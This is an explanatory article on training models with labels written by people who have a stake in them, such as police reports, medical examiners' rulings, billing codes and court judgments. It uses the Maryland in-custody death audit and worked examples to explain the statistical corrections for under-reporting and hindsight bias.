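Reviewers unanimously classed 48 deaths as homicides. The office had classed 12 of these as homicides and the other 36 as undetermined (29), accidents (five) or natural (two). In five more deaths, two of the three reviewers chose homicide and the office had not.

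### How far the Maryland result can be trusted

The cases were less clear than the figure of 36 suggests. Jeff Kukucka, the psychologist who managed the audit, told a state task force that reviewers had at first disagreed on roughly half of them, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Task Force on In-Custody Restraint-Related Death Investigations Minutes* (2025). Discussion may have corrected oversights, or some reviewers may have given in to the others. The medical examiners' guide says that when opinions on manner of death differ, there is often no right or wrong answer. It would be sensible to keep the initial votes as well as the final verdict.

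Task force members asked whether the audit had judged old cases by new standards. Kukucka replied that reviewers used guidelines from 2002, which predate all the deaths. That answers the question well for the definition of homicide but less well for the medicine, because some important research on the dangers of holding people face down appeared after 2019, and reviewers also received recent papers on "excited delirium". This supposed condition of extreme agitation was once a common explanation for deaths in custody, but leading medical organisations have since rejected it.

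The office had cited excited or agitated delirium in 42 of the 87 deaths and ruled one of those a homicide, while the reviewers ruled 25 of them homicides. Its leaders had defended the diagnosis in medical journals, so much of the disagreement could come from sincere belief in a bad theory rather than a wish to protect the police. But among the deaths that reviewers called homicides, the office was less likely to have agreed if the person was Black or if police had restrained them. A stake or a prejudice could produce that pattern, but so could other differences between the cases. Kukucka told CBS News that a retrospective audit can't establish whether bias affected the rulings.

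The reviewers could probably also guess what the audit was meant to detect. The experts' letter and the audit's design were public, and every file described a death after restraint. The state didn't hire anyone who had signed the letter, but reviewers could still have formed an expectation from reading it. Mixing in similar deaths from another state, without telling reviewers which were which, would have shown whether they were quicker than most examiners to choose homicide.

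Prosecutors have since been reviewing the 41 deaths in which at least two reviewers disagreed with the medical examiner's office and chose homicide. One was that of James Adell, who died in 2013 after officers held him face down. In September, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General announced in *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review in 2013* (2026) that it would not reopen the case, because the evidence could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. By late November, the Attorney General's office had reached the same decision in at least five other cases, including those of Thomas Rawls (WCBM, *Maryland OAG finds no basis to reopen investigation into 2006 death*, 2026) and Yekuna McDonald (Guzik, *Maryland AG says no sufficient evidence to reopen 2012 death case*).

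The prosecutors' decisions are consistent with the pathologists' findings, because a death can be a homicide in the medical sense even when there isn't enough evidence to convict anyone.

As of September 2026, the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 rulings. A member of the task force said that the law gives people only 180 days to contest a ruling, while a health department spokesperson told The Banner that the office was waiting for the prosecutors to finish. Anyone who builds a dataset from the official rulings will still get the old labels and would have to take the corrections from the audit.

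### Which cases to relabel first

If there has been no earlier audit, the best start is a modest random sample from every group, including groups that look safe. The remaining reviews should go where they reduce uncertainty most. A standard rule in survey sampling is to divide them among the groups in proportion to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of cases in a group and *p* is the share with a hidden event.

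In the invented police force, 50 of the 4,050 witnessed encounters with no reported force are hidden cases, as are 500 of the 4,500 unwitnessed ones. The rule would assign about 96 of 400 reviews to the witnessed group and 304 to the unwitnessed group. The pilot sample supplies rough values of *p*.

A model can help find suspicious cases, but one trained on the original labels learns to repeat their authors' usual omissions. If officers never report force in stairwells, the model will predict with high confidence that no force was used there. Sending a reviewer the model's least certain cases, as is usual, would then skip the stairwell cases that need review. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm that relied on biased labels to choose cases got back more labels with the same bias. A team with a limited budget should therefore pay for reference labels on some old cases before it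 buys more labels from the same authors.

Suspicious cases don't represent the rest, so a sample that includes extra ones has to be weighted. Suppose auditors flag 1,000 of the 4,500 unwitnessed encounters because an ambulance came or someone complained. They review 200 flagged encounters and find force in 60, then review 200 of the other 3,500 and find it in 11. Each flagged review represents five encounters and each of the others represents 17.5, so the estimate is 60 × 5 + 11 × 17.5, or about 493 hidden cases. Pooling the reviews without weights would give 71 out of 400, which implies about 800. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of 128 cases, not much better than the 138 from the simple random sample, so flagging is more useful for finding individual cases than for estimating the total.

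Cases whose evidence may soon disappear should also move up the list. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025) describes counties that had trouble finding complete files for older deaths. The sample should also be drawn before authors hear about the audit, particularly if the results will affect their pay or discipline, because knowing about the audit changes what they write.

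### When reviewers depend on the author's own records

A reviewer with no stake may still have to work from evidence that the original author chose, described or threw away. Maryland's pathologists saw only what was in the medical examiner's file. Just two of the 87 files contained video, and reviewers often complained that they lacked basic facts about how officers had restrained the person and for how long. The autopsy photographs were sometimes too few or too poor to show what the reviewers needed to see. If the original examiner overlooked an injury and nobody photographed it, three independent reviewers would all miss it too.

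The later review of Adell's death had a similar weakness. Prosecutors relied on files from the police and the medical examiner, and witnesses disagreed about when officers handcuffed Adell. In New York, officers switched on the cameras themselves, and the study could not cover stops they neither recorded nor reported, which are the ones an officer with something to hide would be most likely to leave out.

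Missing recordings can matter more than sampling error. In the invented police force, suppose 900 of the 4,500 encounters have no footage, and the 400 reviewed cases came from the other 3,600. At 11%, those 3,600 contain about 396 hidden uses of force. Since none or all of the 900 could involve force, the true rate for encounters without witnesses could be from 17.9% to 35.9%, even before allowing for sampling error. Reviewing more of the recorded encounters would not narrow that range.

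Auditors can fill some gaps in the official file by looking for records that its author did not control, such as ambulance logs, hospital injury records, bystanders' videos and statements from the people involved. In Maryland, prosecutors give each family 30 days to submit material before making a final decision, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). Relatives have a stake too, but their phone videos or hospital bills could still supply evidence that the file lacks.

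## Modelling the author and correcting the training loss

Once an audit has roughly estimated an author's reporting rate and false-report rate, a team can train on all the other labels and correct for those rates.

Take a group of similar cases in which the fact is present with probability *p*, and call the author's reporting rate *s* and false-report rate *f*. The share of "yes" labels is then

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*,

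and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the invented police force, where *f* is zero, the true rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 20% without witnesses and 0.19 ÷ 0.95 = 20% with them, so the apparent difference between the two halves disappears.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the same equation for medical annotators.

The formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because the author is then equally likely to write "yes" whether or not the fact is present. It is also unreliable when *s* is close to *f*, because dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies any sampling error in *r*. The error doubles for officers without witnesses and grows tenfold for an author who reports only 10% of true cases.

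### A layer between the model and the loss

Division corrects the rate for a whole group, but a model has to give a probability for each case, and few cases are exactly alike. Engineers can instead build the equation into training:

1. The model takes in the description of an encounter and outputs *p*, the probability that the officer used force.
2. An extra layer looks up *s* and *f* for that author and that stake, and converts *p* into *r*, the probability that the report mentions force.
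3. The loss compares *r* with the label, and training adjusts the model while *s* and *f* stay fixed.
4. After training, the engineers remove the layer and use *p*.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this *forward correction*. Its effect is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of force, but the report doesn't mention any:

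| | Probability of such a report, according to the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No correction layer | 10% | 2.30 |
| Layer, with witnesses (*s* = 0.95) | 14.5% | 1.93 |
| Layer, without witnesses (*s* = 0.50) | 55% | 0.60 |

Without the layer, training pushes the model hard towards "no force" when a report doesn't mention force. With the layer, that omission is treated as strong evidence that no force was used if people were watching, and as weak evidence if nobody was.

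The layer also provides a safe way to use the witness field, because there the field affects only the prediction of what the officer will write. As an input to the model, it made predictions of force worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule would suggest. If officers really do use less force in front of witnesses, the field belongs in both the model and the layer, and the rates have to come from an audit or some other outside source.

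Patrini and colleagues also describe a *backward correction*, which changes the loss instead of the model's output. If officers report half of their uses of force and invent none, each report that mentions force counts as two encounters with force minus one without. When 10 of 100 reports mention force, the weighted totals are 20 encounters with force and 80 without, which are the true numbers.

Patrini and colleagues prove that both corrections lead to the same best model as clean labels would, given the right error rates, enough data and a flexible enough model. They tested both methods on images and text, mostly with label errors they had added themselves. Forward correction did better, partly because it doesn't require inverting the table of error rates, a step that can be unstable. The main difficulty was estimating the error rates.

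Their proofs assume that an author's error rates depend only on the true answer. Looking up *s* and *f* by stake relaxes that assumption, but it must still hold among cases with the same stake. Suppose officers without witnesses report 20% of shoves and 80% of Taser uses, for an average of 50%. If shoves and Taser uses each occur in 20% of the encounters where they are a risk, a layer with *s* = 0.50 would lead the model to estimate the rates as 8% for shoves and 32% for Taser uses. The average could still be right, but the model would miss most of the shoves.

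### What a wrong rate does

If the team wrongly assumed the reporting rate without witnesses was 70%, the corrected rate of force would be 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. That is well short of 20%, though closer than the uncorrected 10%.

False reports lower the estimate. If officers also invented force in 2% of the encounters without it, and everything else stayed the same, a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02), or 16.7%.

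When there are more than two possible labels, the error rates form a matrix, and a small mistake in it can change which label comes out as most likely. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes. With the correct matrix, the fourth class is the most likely at 30%, ahead of the third at 25%. Slightly changing two entries lowers the fourth to 26% and raises the third to 28%.

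Testing the model on held-back labels from the same authors would not expose the mistake, because 10% of reports would mention force either with a reporting rate of 70% and a true rate of 14.3% or with a reporting rate of 50% and a true rate of 20%.

### Why the labels can't supply both numbers

When there are no false reports, the labels determine only the product of *s* and *p*, so heavy under-reporting can look the same as rare use of force. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) states the general rule that nobody can work out the error rates from the labels without a further assumption.

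False reports add another unknown, which is why codes alone couldn't settle the dispute over anaemia.

An audit can separate the numbers by measuring *s* and *f* directly. It takes less work to use *anchor points*, cases where the fact is almost certainly present. The share of them labelled "yes" is the reporting rate. Patrini and colleagues find anchor points automatically by picking the cases where a model trained on the uncorrected labels is most confident.

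Anchor points, which are cases whose true label is known, are risky when authors have a stake in what they report. Hospital records of patients with Taser darts in their skin would identify encounters in which an officer certainly used force. But an officer who knows about the hospital visit has little hope of hiding that he used the Taser. If officers report 80% of those cases and the team applies that figure to all uses of force, it will correct a reported rate of 10% to an estimated true rate of 12.5%, which is too low if officers report other uses of force less often.

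Some questions need only a comparison between groups. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when its actual frequency is unknown. One of their examples is violence by an intimate partner, which doctors are thought to diagnose in only about a quarter of true cases. The method makes three assumptions:

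- there are no false reports;
- within each group, every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis;
- people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

The chance of a diagnosis is then the chance of the condition given the symptoms, times the group's reporting rate. Shanmugam and Pierson train a small neural network with one adjustable reporting rate per group. The network can't determine the absolute size of either factor, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same chance of a diagnosis. But the unknown scale is the same for every group, so it cancels when they divide one group's average chance of the condition by another's.

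Suppose a quarter of the invented force's encounters are arrests, both with and without witnesses:

| Reports that mention force | Arrests | Other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| No witnesses | 25% | 5% |

In both columns, the rate is 1.9 times as high with witnesses as without. The method assumes that an arrest is equally likely to involve force whether or not anyone is watching. Under that assumption, the whole difference comes from reporting, and the true rates are equal. They could be anywhere from 19%, if officers report everything in front of witnesses, to 40%, if every arrest involves force.

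Officers who reported everything but used 1.9 times as much force in front of witnesses would produce the same table. The method rules out that explanation by assumption. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a less restricted model fits better and whether the predicted diagnosis rates are accurate in each group. Those checks would detect a ratio that differed between arrests and other encounters, but the model would pass them in this case.

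### Estimating error rates from several authors

When several people label the same cases, their disagreements can be used to estimate how often each is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) did this for patient records without knowing the true answers.

If nothing else is known, estimating the true rate and each author's *s* and *f* requires at least three authors. Two authors leave five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four possible combinations of their yes-or-no labels give only three independent numbers. Three authors give seven numbers for seven unknowns. *InstanT* (2023) includes a theorem that three informative labels are both necessary and sufficient.

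The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the authors' error rates, as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, documentation for crowdsourcing software, explains:

1. Start with a guess at each answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true, and calculate each author's reporting rate and false-report rate.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate authors.
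4. Repeat the last two steps, counting uncertain answers in proportion to their probability, until the numbers settle.

In the third step, the weight for "force" starts at *p* and is multiplied by *s* for each officer who reported force and by 1 − *s* for each who didn't. The weight for "no force" starts at 1 − *p* and is multiplied by *f* for each officer who reported force and by 1 − *f* for each who didn't. The probability of force is the first weight divided by the sum of the two.

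Suppose three officers attend each of 1,000 encounters without witnesses and write separate reports. They use force in 200 encounters, and each officer reports half of these. In one version they decide independently what to leave out, and in the other they share a stake and all leave out the same cases:

| | Independent omissions | Shared omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All three report force | 25 | 100 |
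| Two report force | 75 | 0 |
| One reports force | 75 | 0 |
| Nobody reports force | 825 | 900 |
| Estimated reporting rate of each officer | 50% | 100% |
| Estimated rate of force | 20% | 10% |

If officers omit force independently of one another, a majority reports force in only 100 encounters. But in many of those, a colleague did not report it, so the algorithm infers that officers leave force out. After one round, its estimate of the rate of force rises from 10% to 11%. Further rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", gradually bring the estimate to 20%.

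With shared omissions, the majority vote also labels 100 encounters as involving force, but every officer reported force in exactly those 100. The algorithm therefore estimates that the officers never make mistakes, and it stops after one round. If each officer also independently forgot to report 10% of the force they meant to report, the algorithm would detect the forgetting but still miss the shared omissions.

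The algorithm assumes that different authors' labels are independent given the true answer. For cases with several kinds of label at once, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three labels are no longer enough when this assumption fails.

Reports from an author with a different stake would help more than reports from a fourth officer. If ambulance crews logged force in 60 of the 200 encounters and officers reported it in 30 of those 60, the officers' reporting rate would be about 50%. This estimate holds only if the encounters in the ambulance logs are typical, and officers may be more careful to report force when they know an ambulance came.

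Shared stakes also weaken quality checks. Suppose reviewers approve correct labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four, so five approvals turn even odds into more than 1,000 to 1. But if the reviewers share the author's stake and would approve the label whether or not it was correct, the odds stay even.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which assume independent reviewers can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their alternative tracks whether the label is wrong, whether a shared bias is present, and how the two are related. It uses this to decide whether to accept the label, ask another reviewer, get a new label or send the case for a final judgement.

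In experiments, tracking the two questions together reduced the expected penalty for errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking them separately. The method's choices are provably the best only if the team already knows how strongly each kind of bias affects reviewers.

### Separating skill from the threshold for a diagnosis

The reporting rate alone doesn't explain why an author misses cases. A doctor may be poor at recognising an illness, or may recognise it but want stronger evidence before recording it. Paying more for a diagnosis would mainly change how much evidence the doctor wants.

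Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two for pneumonia. They analysed 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system, read by 3,199 radiologists. X-rays usually went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients. A case counted as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. The model allowed for a small share of patients who caught pneumonia after the X-ray.

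Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how much evidence they wanted before making a diagnosis.

Two hypothetical radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients and catches 45 of the cases, while the second diagnoses it in 120 and catches 40. The second must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Diagnosing more readily can't alone explain the difference, because the first could diagnose another 30 patients and still catch at least 45 cases.

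In Chan and colleagues' model, each patient has an underlying level of illness, and the radiologist sees a noisy signal of it. *Skill* is the correlation between the signal and the illness level. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a *threshold*, which depends on how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm. If a missed case is β times as bad, diagnosing makes sense when the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1/(1 + β).

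The average β was 6.71, which implies diagnosing anyone with more than a 13% chance of pneumonia. Skill averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Giving every radiologist the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses. Giving them all the same β would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on misses.

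When a stake lowers an author's threshold, both *s* and *f* rise, and a given gain in *s* brings a larger rise in *f* when the author is less skilled. A team whose correction layer raises only the reporting rate for diagnoses that pay more will therefore treat too many of the extra labels as true.

Chan and colleagues' β reflects a radiologist's personal caution and any mistaken beliefs about their own skill, as well as any financial stake. To isolate the stake, a team would need to see β change when the payment changed. The method also requires missed cases to be discovered later. This often happens with untreated pneumonia, because the patient returns to hospital, but an unreported shove may never be recorded.

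### Modelling a coder's style

Medical coders read a clinician's note and choose billing codes for it. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, looked at 110 notes that two teams had coded independently. On average, both teams chose only 73% of the codes that either team gave to a note. Professional coders then reviewed every code and judged nearly 90% of one team's and 86% of the other's to be defensible. Removing the codes they did not judge defensible raised agreement only to 77%.

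Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to *style*, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to code and how much evidence to require. They model *p*(code | note, style) instead of predicting codes from the note alone. Style determines which codes a coder chooses from those that official guidelines allow.

Ten scores, each from 1 to 5, describe a coder's style. One measures how readily the coder infers a diagnosis that the note doesn't name. In the invented hospital, a coder who scores 1 would add no diagnosis based on a blood-oxygen reading of 89%, while a coder who scores 5 might add respiratory failure. Another score ranges from billing a visit at the lowest defensible level to billing it at the highest supportable level.

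A language model scored 150 coded visits from each dataset. The researchers averaged the scores, turned them into written instructions and gave these to another language model along with each new note. They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a model for finding the reference codes and penalises it for adding others:

| Dataset | No style | Dataset's own style | Every score set to 5 |
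|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 14.4 |
| Shared outpatient notes, one team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
| Shared outpatient notes, other team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 25.3 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 38.4 |

Style instructions helped with every outpatient dataset but not with the discharge summaries. Shing and colleagues designed their scores for visits with about two codes each, and they suspect that the scores don't suit hospital stays with more than 14.

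Some of the gain probably came from clearer instructions rather than from the information about style. Across all five datasets, the average score rose from 41.8 without style information to 56.2 with it, but a more carefully written prompt without that information reached 49.5. The two teams that coded the same notes also had nearly identical average styles, so the ten style scores don't explain most of their disagreement.

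Shing and colleagues don't try to explain where styles come from, but comparing a hospital's style across insurers that pay differently could suggest whether payment influences it.

Matching a hospital's style makes a model better at predicting what that hospital will bill. No style setting corresponds to the patient's true condition, so a team that wants to predict illness still needs reference labels. The model also does not account for how the note was written. If a documentation specialist's query has already led the doctor to write "respiratory failure", even the most cautious coder may include it.

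### How much an author with a stake will reveal

All these corrections assume that the labels contain the needed information in some form, but economic theory suggests that a stake can also remove information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's report.

In the standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, such as how ill a patient is, and every value is equally likely. The receiver wants to act on the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were higher by an amount *b*. The sender faces no direct penalty for any report, true or false, and both sides know *b*.

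The receiver can't solve the problem by subtracting *b* from each report. A sender who expected this would add *b* twice, the receiver would subtract more, and exact reports would lose their meaning. In the stable outcome, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

The number of ranges follows from what happens at a boundary. A sender whose number lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and the other. The receiver responds to each report with the midpoint of its range, so the sender's preferred action must be halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest of *N* ranges has length *ℓ*, then

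*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, it is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the sender can send at most three distinguishable messages:

| Message | Range of true values | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A patient at 0.5 and a patient at 0.95 get the same label, so adjusting the labels alone can't distinguish them. With *b* = 0.01 there can be at most seven messages, and with *b* = 0.25 there can be only one, from which the receiver learns nothing. Outcomes with fewer messages than the maximum are also stable, according to lecture notes from Columbia University.

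Real records may break several of the model's assumptions. People and institutions that file false reports usually risk punishment, since an officer can lose a job and a hospital can face a fraud case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which senders can withhold facts but can't lie about them. The invented officers, who leave out force but never make it up, are closer to the senders in those models.

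The sender may also not know the fact. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies senders who must spend resources to learn it, and mentions doctors diagnosing patients as an example. A doctor may never order the test that would distinguish 0.5 from 0.95. But if the record includes a blood test, a reader may be able to use the result to distinguish two patients with the same label.

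The assumption that the receiver knows about the bias and allows for it is perhaps the least realistic one for training data. If an insurer takes reports at face value, a hospital can add 0.05 to every patient's number. A team that later trains on those records could subtract 0.05 and recover the exact values, except near the top of the scale. So labels written before anyone corrected for the bias may contain more detail than later ones.

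## Training on written accounts

Up to now a label has been a yes, a no or a number, and an author with a stake could distort only that one answer. Police reports, doctors' notes and court judgments are also training data in their own right. Engineers often *fine-tune* a language model, meaning that they continue its training on a particular kind of text. The model reads each account from the start and gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is

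−log *p*(*w*₁) − log *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) − log *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) − …,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words the author wrote. Every word is therefore a label, and the author chose all of them. The author also chose the topics. A form with a box for force gets a yes or a no each time, but a narrative can skip the subject. Correcting a narrative as one corrects a box would take a reporting rate for every fact the author might have mentioned.

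### One stop report, clause by clause

An officer in the invented police force writes this after an encounter without witnesses:

> At 11.40 p.m. I saw a grey Honda weaving in its lane on Mill Road and stopped it. The driver appeared nervous and made furtive movements towards the centre console. Fearing for my safety, I ordered him out. He was assisted to the ground and handcuffed. I searched the car and found no weapon.

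Suppose a camera recorded the encounter. The clauses sort like this:

| Clause | Type | What the footage shows |
|---|---|---|
| 11.40 p.m., grey Honda, Mill Road | Observed | The same |
| "weaving in its lane" | Inferred; also justifies the stop | The car follows a bend |
| "appeared nervous" | Inferred | The driver talks quickly |
| "furtive movements" | Inferred; also justifies the search | He reaches for his papers |
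| "Fearing for my safety" | Justifying | Nothing either way |
| "assisted to the ground" | Observed, in softened words | Three officers pull him down |
| "found no weapon" | Observed | The same |
| (no clause) | Missing | The officer had asked for the papers; the driver's wrist is bleeding |

A reader can sort most statements in a police report by asking whether a camera could have recorded what the statement describes, and whether the stop or search would be harder to defend without that statement. Only a second source can show what the report leaves out. If the report uses "assisted" to describe force, someone coding it for force could easily enter a 0, because the word sounds like help.

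Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 reports of car searches with the words "appeared nervous and", and 800 of them continue with "made furtive movements". The model with the lowest loss gives that continuation a probability of 80%, whether 800 of the drivers made such movements or only 80 did. If an officer used this model to draft a report from notes that mention only a stop, a search and no weapon, it would tend to add that the driver appeared nervous and made furtive movements, giving the search a justification that the notes lack. If the officer noted that three officers pulled the driver down, the model would tend to write "assisted to the ground". It would rarely mention a request for papers or a bleeding wrist, because training on reports that omit such details lowers the probability of mentioning them.

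### Things present that nobody mentions

*Reporting bias* is the gap between what was there and what the author mentioned. It can arise even when the author has no stake in the account. People who caption photographs will mention that a scooter is yellow but not that bananas are, because bananas are usually yellow.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, tried to learn what is in a picture from captions with such gaps. For each of 1,000 common words, their model makes two estimates from the image *I*. One is *v*, the probability that the thing is present (*z* = 1) or absent (*z* = 0). The other is *r*, the probability that people mention it (*y* = 1) or don't (*y* = 0), given its presence or absence. Together they predict the caption:

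*h*(*y* | *I*) = *r*(*y* | *z* = 1, *I*) *v*(*z* = 1 | *I*) + *r*(*y* | *z* = 0, *I*) *v*(*z* = 0 | *I*).

If the model is 90% sure that the bananas are yellow, and people mention the colour of yellow bananas 10% of the time and never call other bananas yellow, it predicts a 9% chance of the word. A missing "yellow" then costs it almost nothing. This is the correction layer from the previous section, except that the reporting rate and false-report rate can differ for every image and no audit supplies them. The model learns them as follows:

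1. One image network feeds both estimates. For *r*, it scores the four combinations of present or absent and mentioned or not, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and divides to get the chance of a mention in each case.
2. For the first two passes through the training images, *r* stays fixed so that people mention everything present and nothing absent. The model is then an ordinary classifier.
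3. For the last two passes, *r* is free to change, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the log loss of *h* against the captions. The model never sees a true label for *z*.

Misra and colleagues scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for ranking images with the right label above the others:

| Test | Ordinary model | *v* (present) | *h* (mentioned) |
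|---|---|---|---|
| Words in captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Objects really in the image, 73 kinds | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Tags on Flickr photographs | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

A model trained on true labels for the 73 kinds of object scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. Adding the same number of parameters without the two-part structure gave no gain on captions. The method lost most of its gain when *r* ignored the image, so what people leave out evidently depends on the scene.

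The separation itself is less impressive. On the real objects, *v* beat *h* by only 0.3 points, though *v* is supposed to undo people's omissions and *h* to copy them. Misra and colleagues attribute the small gap to lower label noise in those 73 kinds of object. The near-doubling on Flickr is a gain in predicting the tags people wrote, not in finding what they left out.

When writers have a stake in what they report, the method has the familiar problem that labels determine only the product of presence and reporting. Suppose both parts of the model are given whether there were witnesses. In the half of cases without witnesses, the first two passes would push *v* towards 10%, the rate at which officers report force. A *v* of 10% with full reporting already gives the lowest possible loss, so letting *r* vary would not make training push *v* to the true 20%.

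This early result used image networks that are now long out of date. Shanmugam and Pierson's later method for under-diagnosed conditions relies on the same distinction between whether something is present and whether it is reported. Nobody seems to have published a test of the image method on long accounts written by people with a stake in what they say.

### Facts written after the verdict

An author who already knows the outcome can choose the facts that fit it. The best-studied example is the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints against states and publishes judgments with a separate section on the facts. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues removed the verdicts from 584 judgments and trained simple models to predict them from the remaining text. The models were right 79% of the time on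 average, and the facts section was the most useful part.

Aletras and colleagues used judgments because they had no access to the original applications. They acknowledged that the Court's wording of the facts might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They thought this risk was limited, because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established and the parties seldom dispute its summary. But the summary can still be selective even if both parties accept it.

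Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, found a way to test this. The Court sends some complaints to the accused government with a summary of the applicant's story and a list of questions, often years before it rules. The researchers trained models once on these early documents and once on the facts in the final decisions, using the same cases. Each test year came after all the training years. The scores are F-scores, averaged over "violation" and "no violation", with 1 as a perfect score:

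| Text and model | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling, word-sequence model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Before the ruling, neural language model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| After the ruling, word-sequence model | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| After the ruling, neural language model | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

For four years, the later text was far easier to predict from, and the neural model had an advantage over the simpler one only on that text. Trimming the later text to the length of the earlier text made little difference, so extra length was not the reason. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. The advantage disappeared in 2020, and they could not explain why after checking the length of the cases, the vocabulary and the mix of countries.

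Hindsight probably explains only part of the gap, even in the other years. The early documents give only the applicant's side, while the final ones also draw on the government's evidence, so even a neutral writer would have produced a more informative text the second time. Some of the "no violation" cases were also dismissals rather than full judgments. If the Court describes facts differently in dismissals, the model may have detected the type of document.

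*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. The rest mostly worked from the text of the judgment. Kapoor and colleagues class this mistake as *leakage*, where a model's input contains information about the answer that the model would not have in real use.

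Police officers write stop reports after the search, so what they found can influence what they write. An officer who found a gun has a strong reason to remember the driver's hand being near the console. A model that predicts weapons from these reports may therefore be relying partly on the result of the search.

### One author for the text and the label

The Court's judges write both the facts and the verdict. Similarly, an officer writes the narrative and ticks the box for the reason. A model that reads a doctor's notes may predict what the doctor suspected instead of the patient's illness.

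Suppose officers search 200 of 1,000 drivers, then write "furtive movements" in 180 of those 200 reports and in 8 of the other 800. A model that predicts a search whenever the phrase appears is right 972 times out of 1,000. Suppose also that the footage shows such movements in 10% of the drivers who were searched and 10% of those who weren't. The movements then don't help predict a search, and the model has only learned to recognise an officer's explanation of one. On live video, it would do no better than guessing.

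Testing a model on held-back reports from the same officers can't show how much it relies on the officers' conclusions. A better test is to have someone watch the footage up to the moment before the search, without knowing what followed, and describe the driver. If a model trained on these descriptions is much worse at predicting searches than one trained on an equal number of officers' narratives, the second model probably relied heavily on the officers' conclusions. Some of the difference could still come from things the officers saw and the camera missed.

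### North Carolina's prosecutors before and after cameras

Prosecutors also have to decide cases from one author's account. Police across North Carolina adopted body cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, depending mostly on when they got funding. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) uses this timing to compare early and late adopters, and links a survey of 203 prosecutors to the 505,787 cases they handled.

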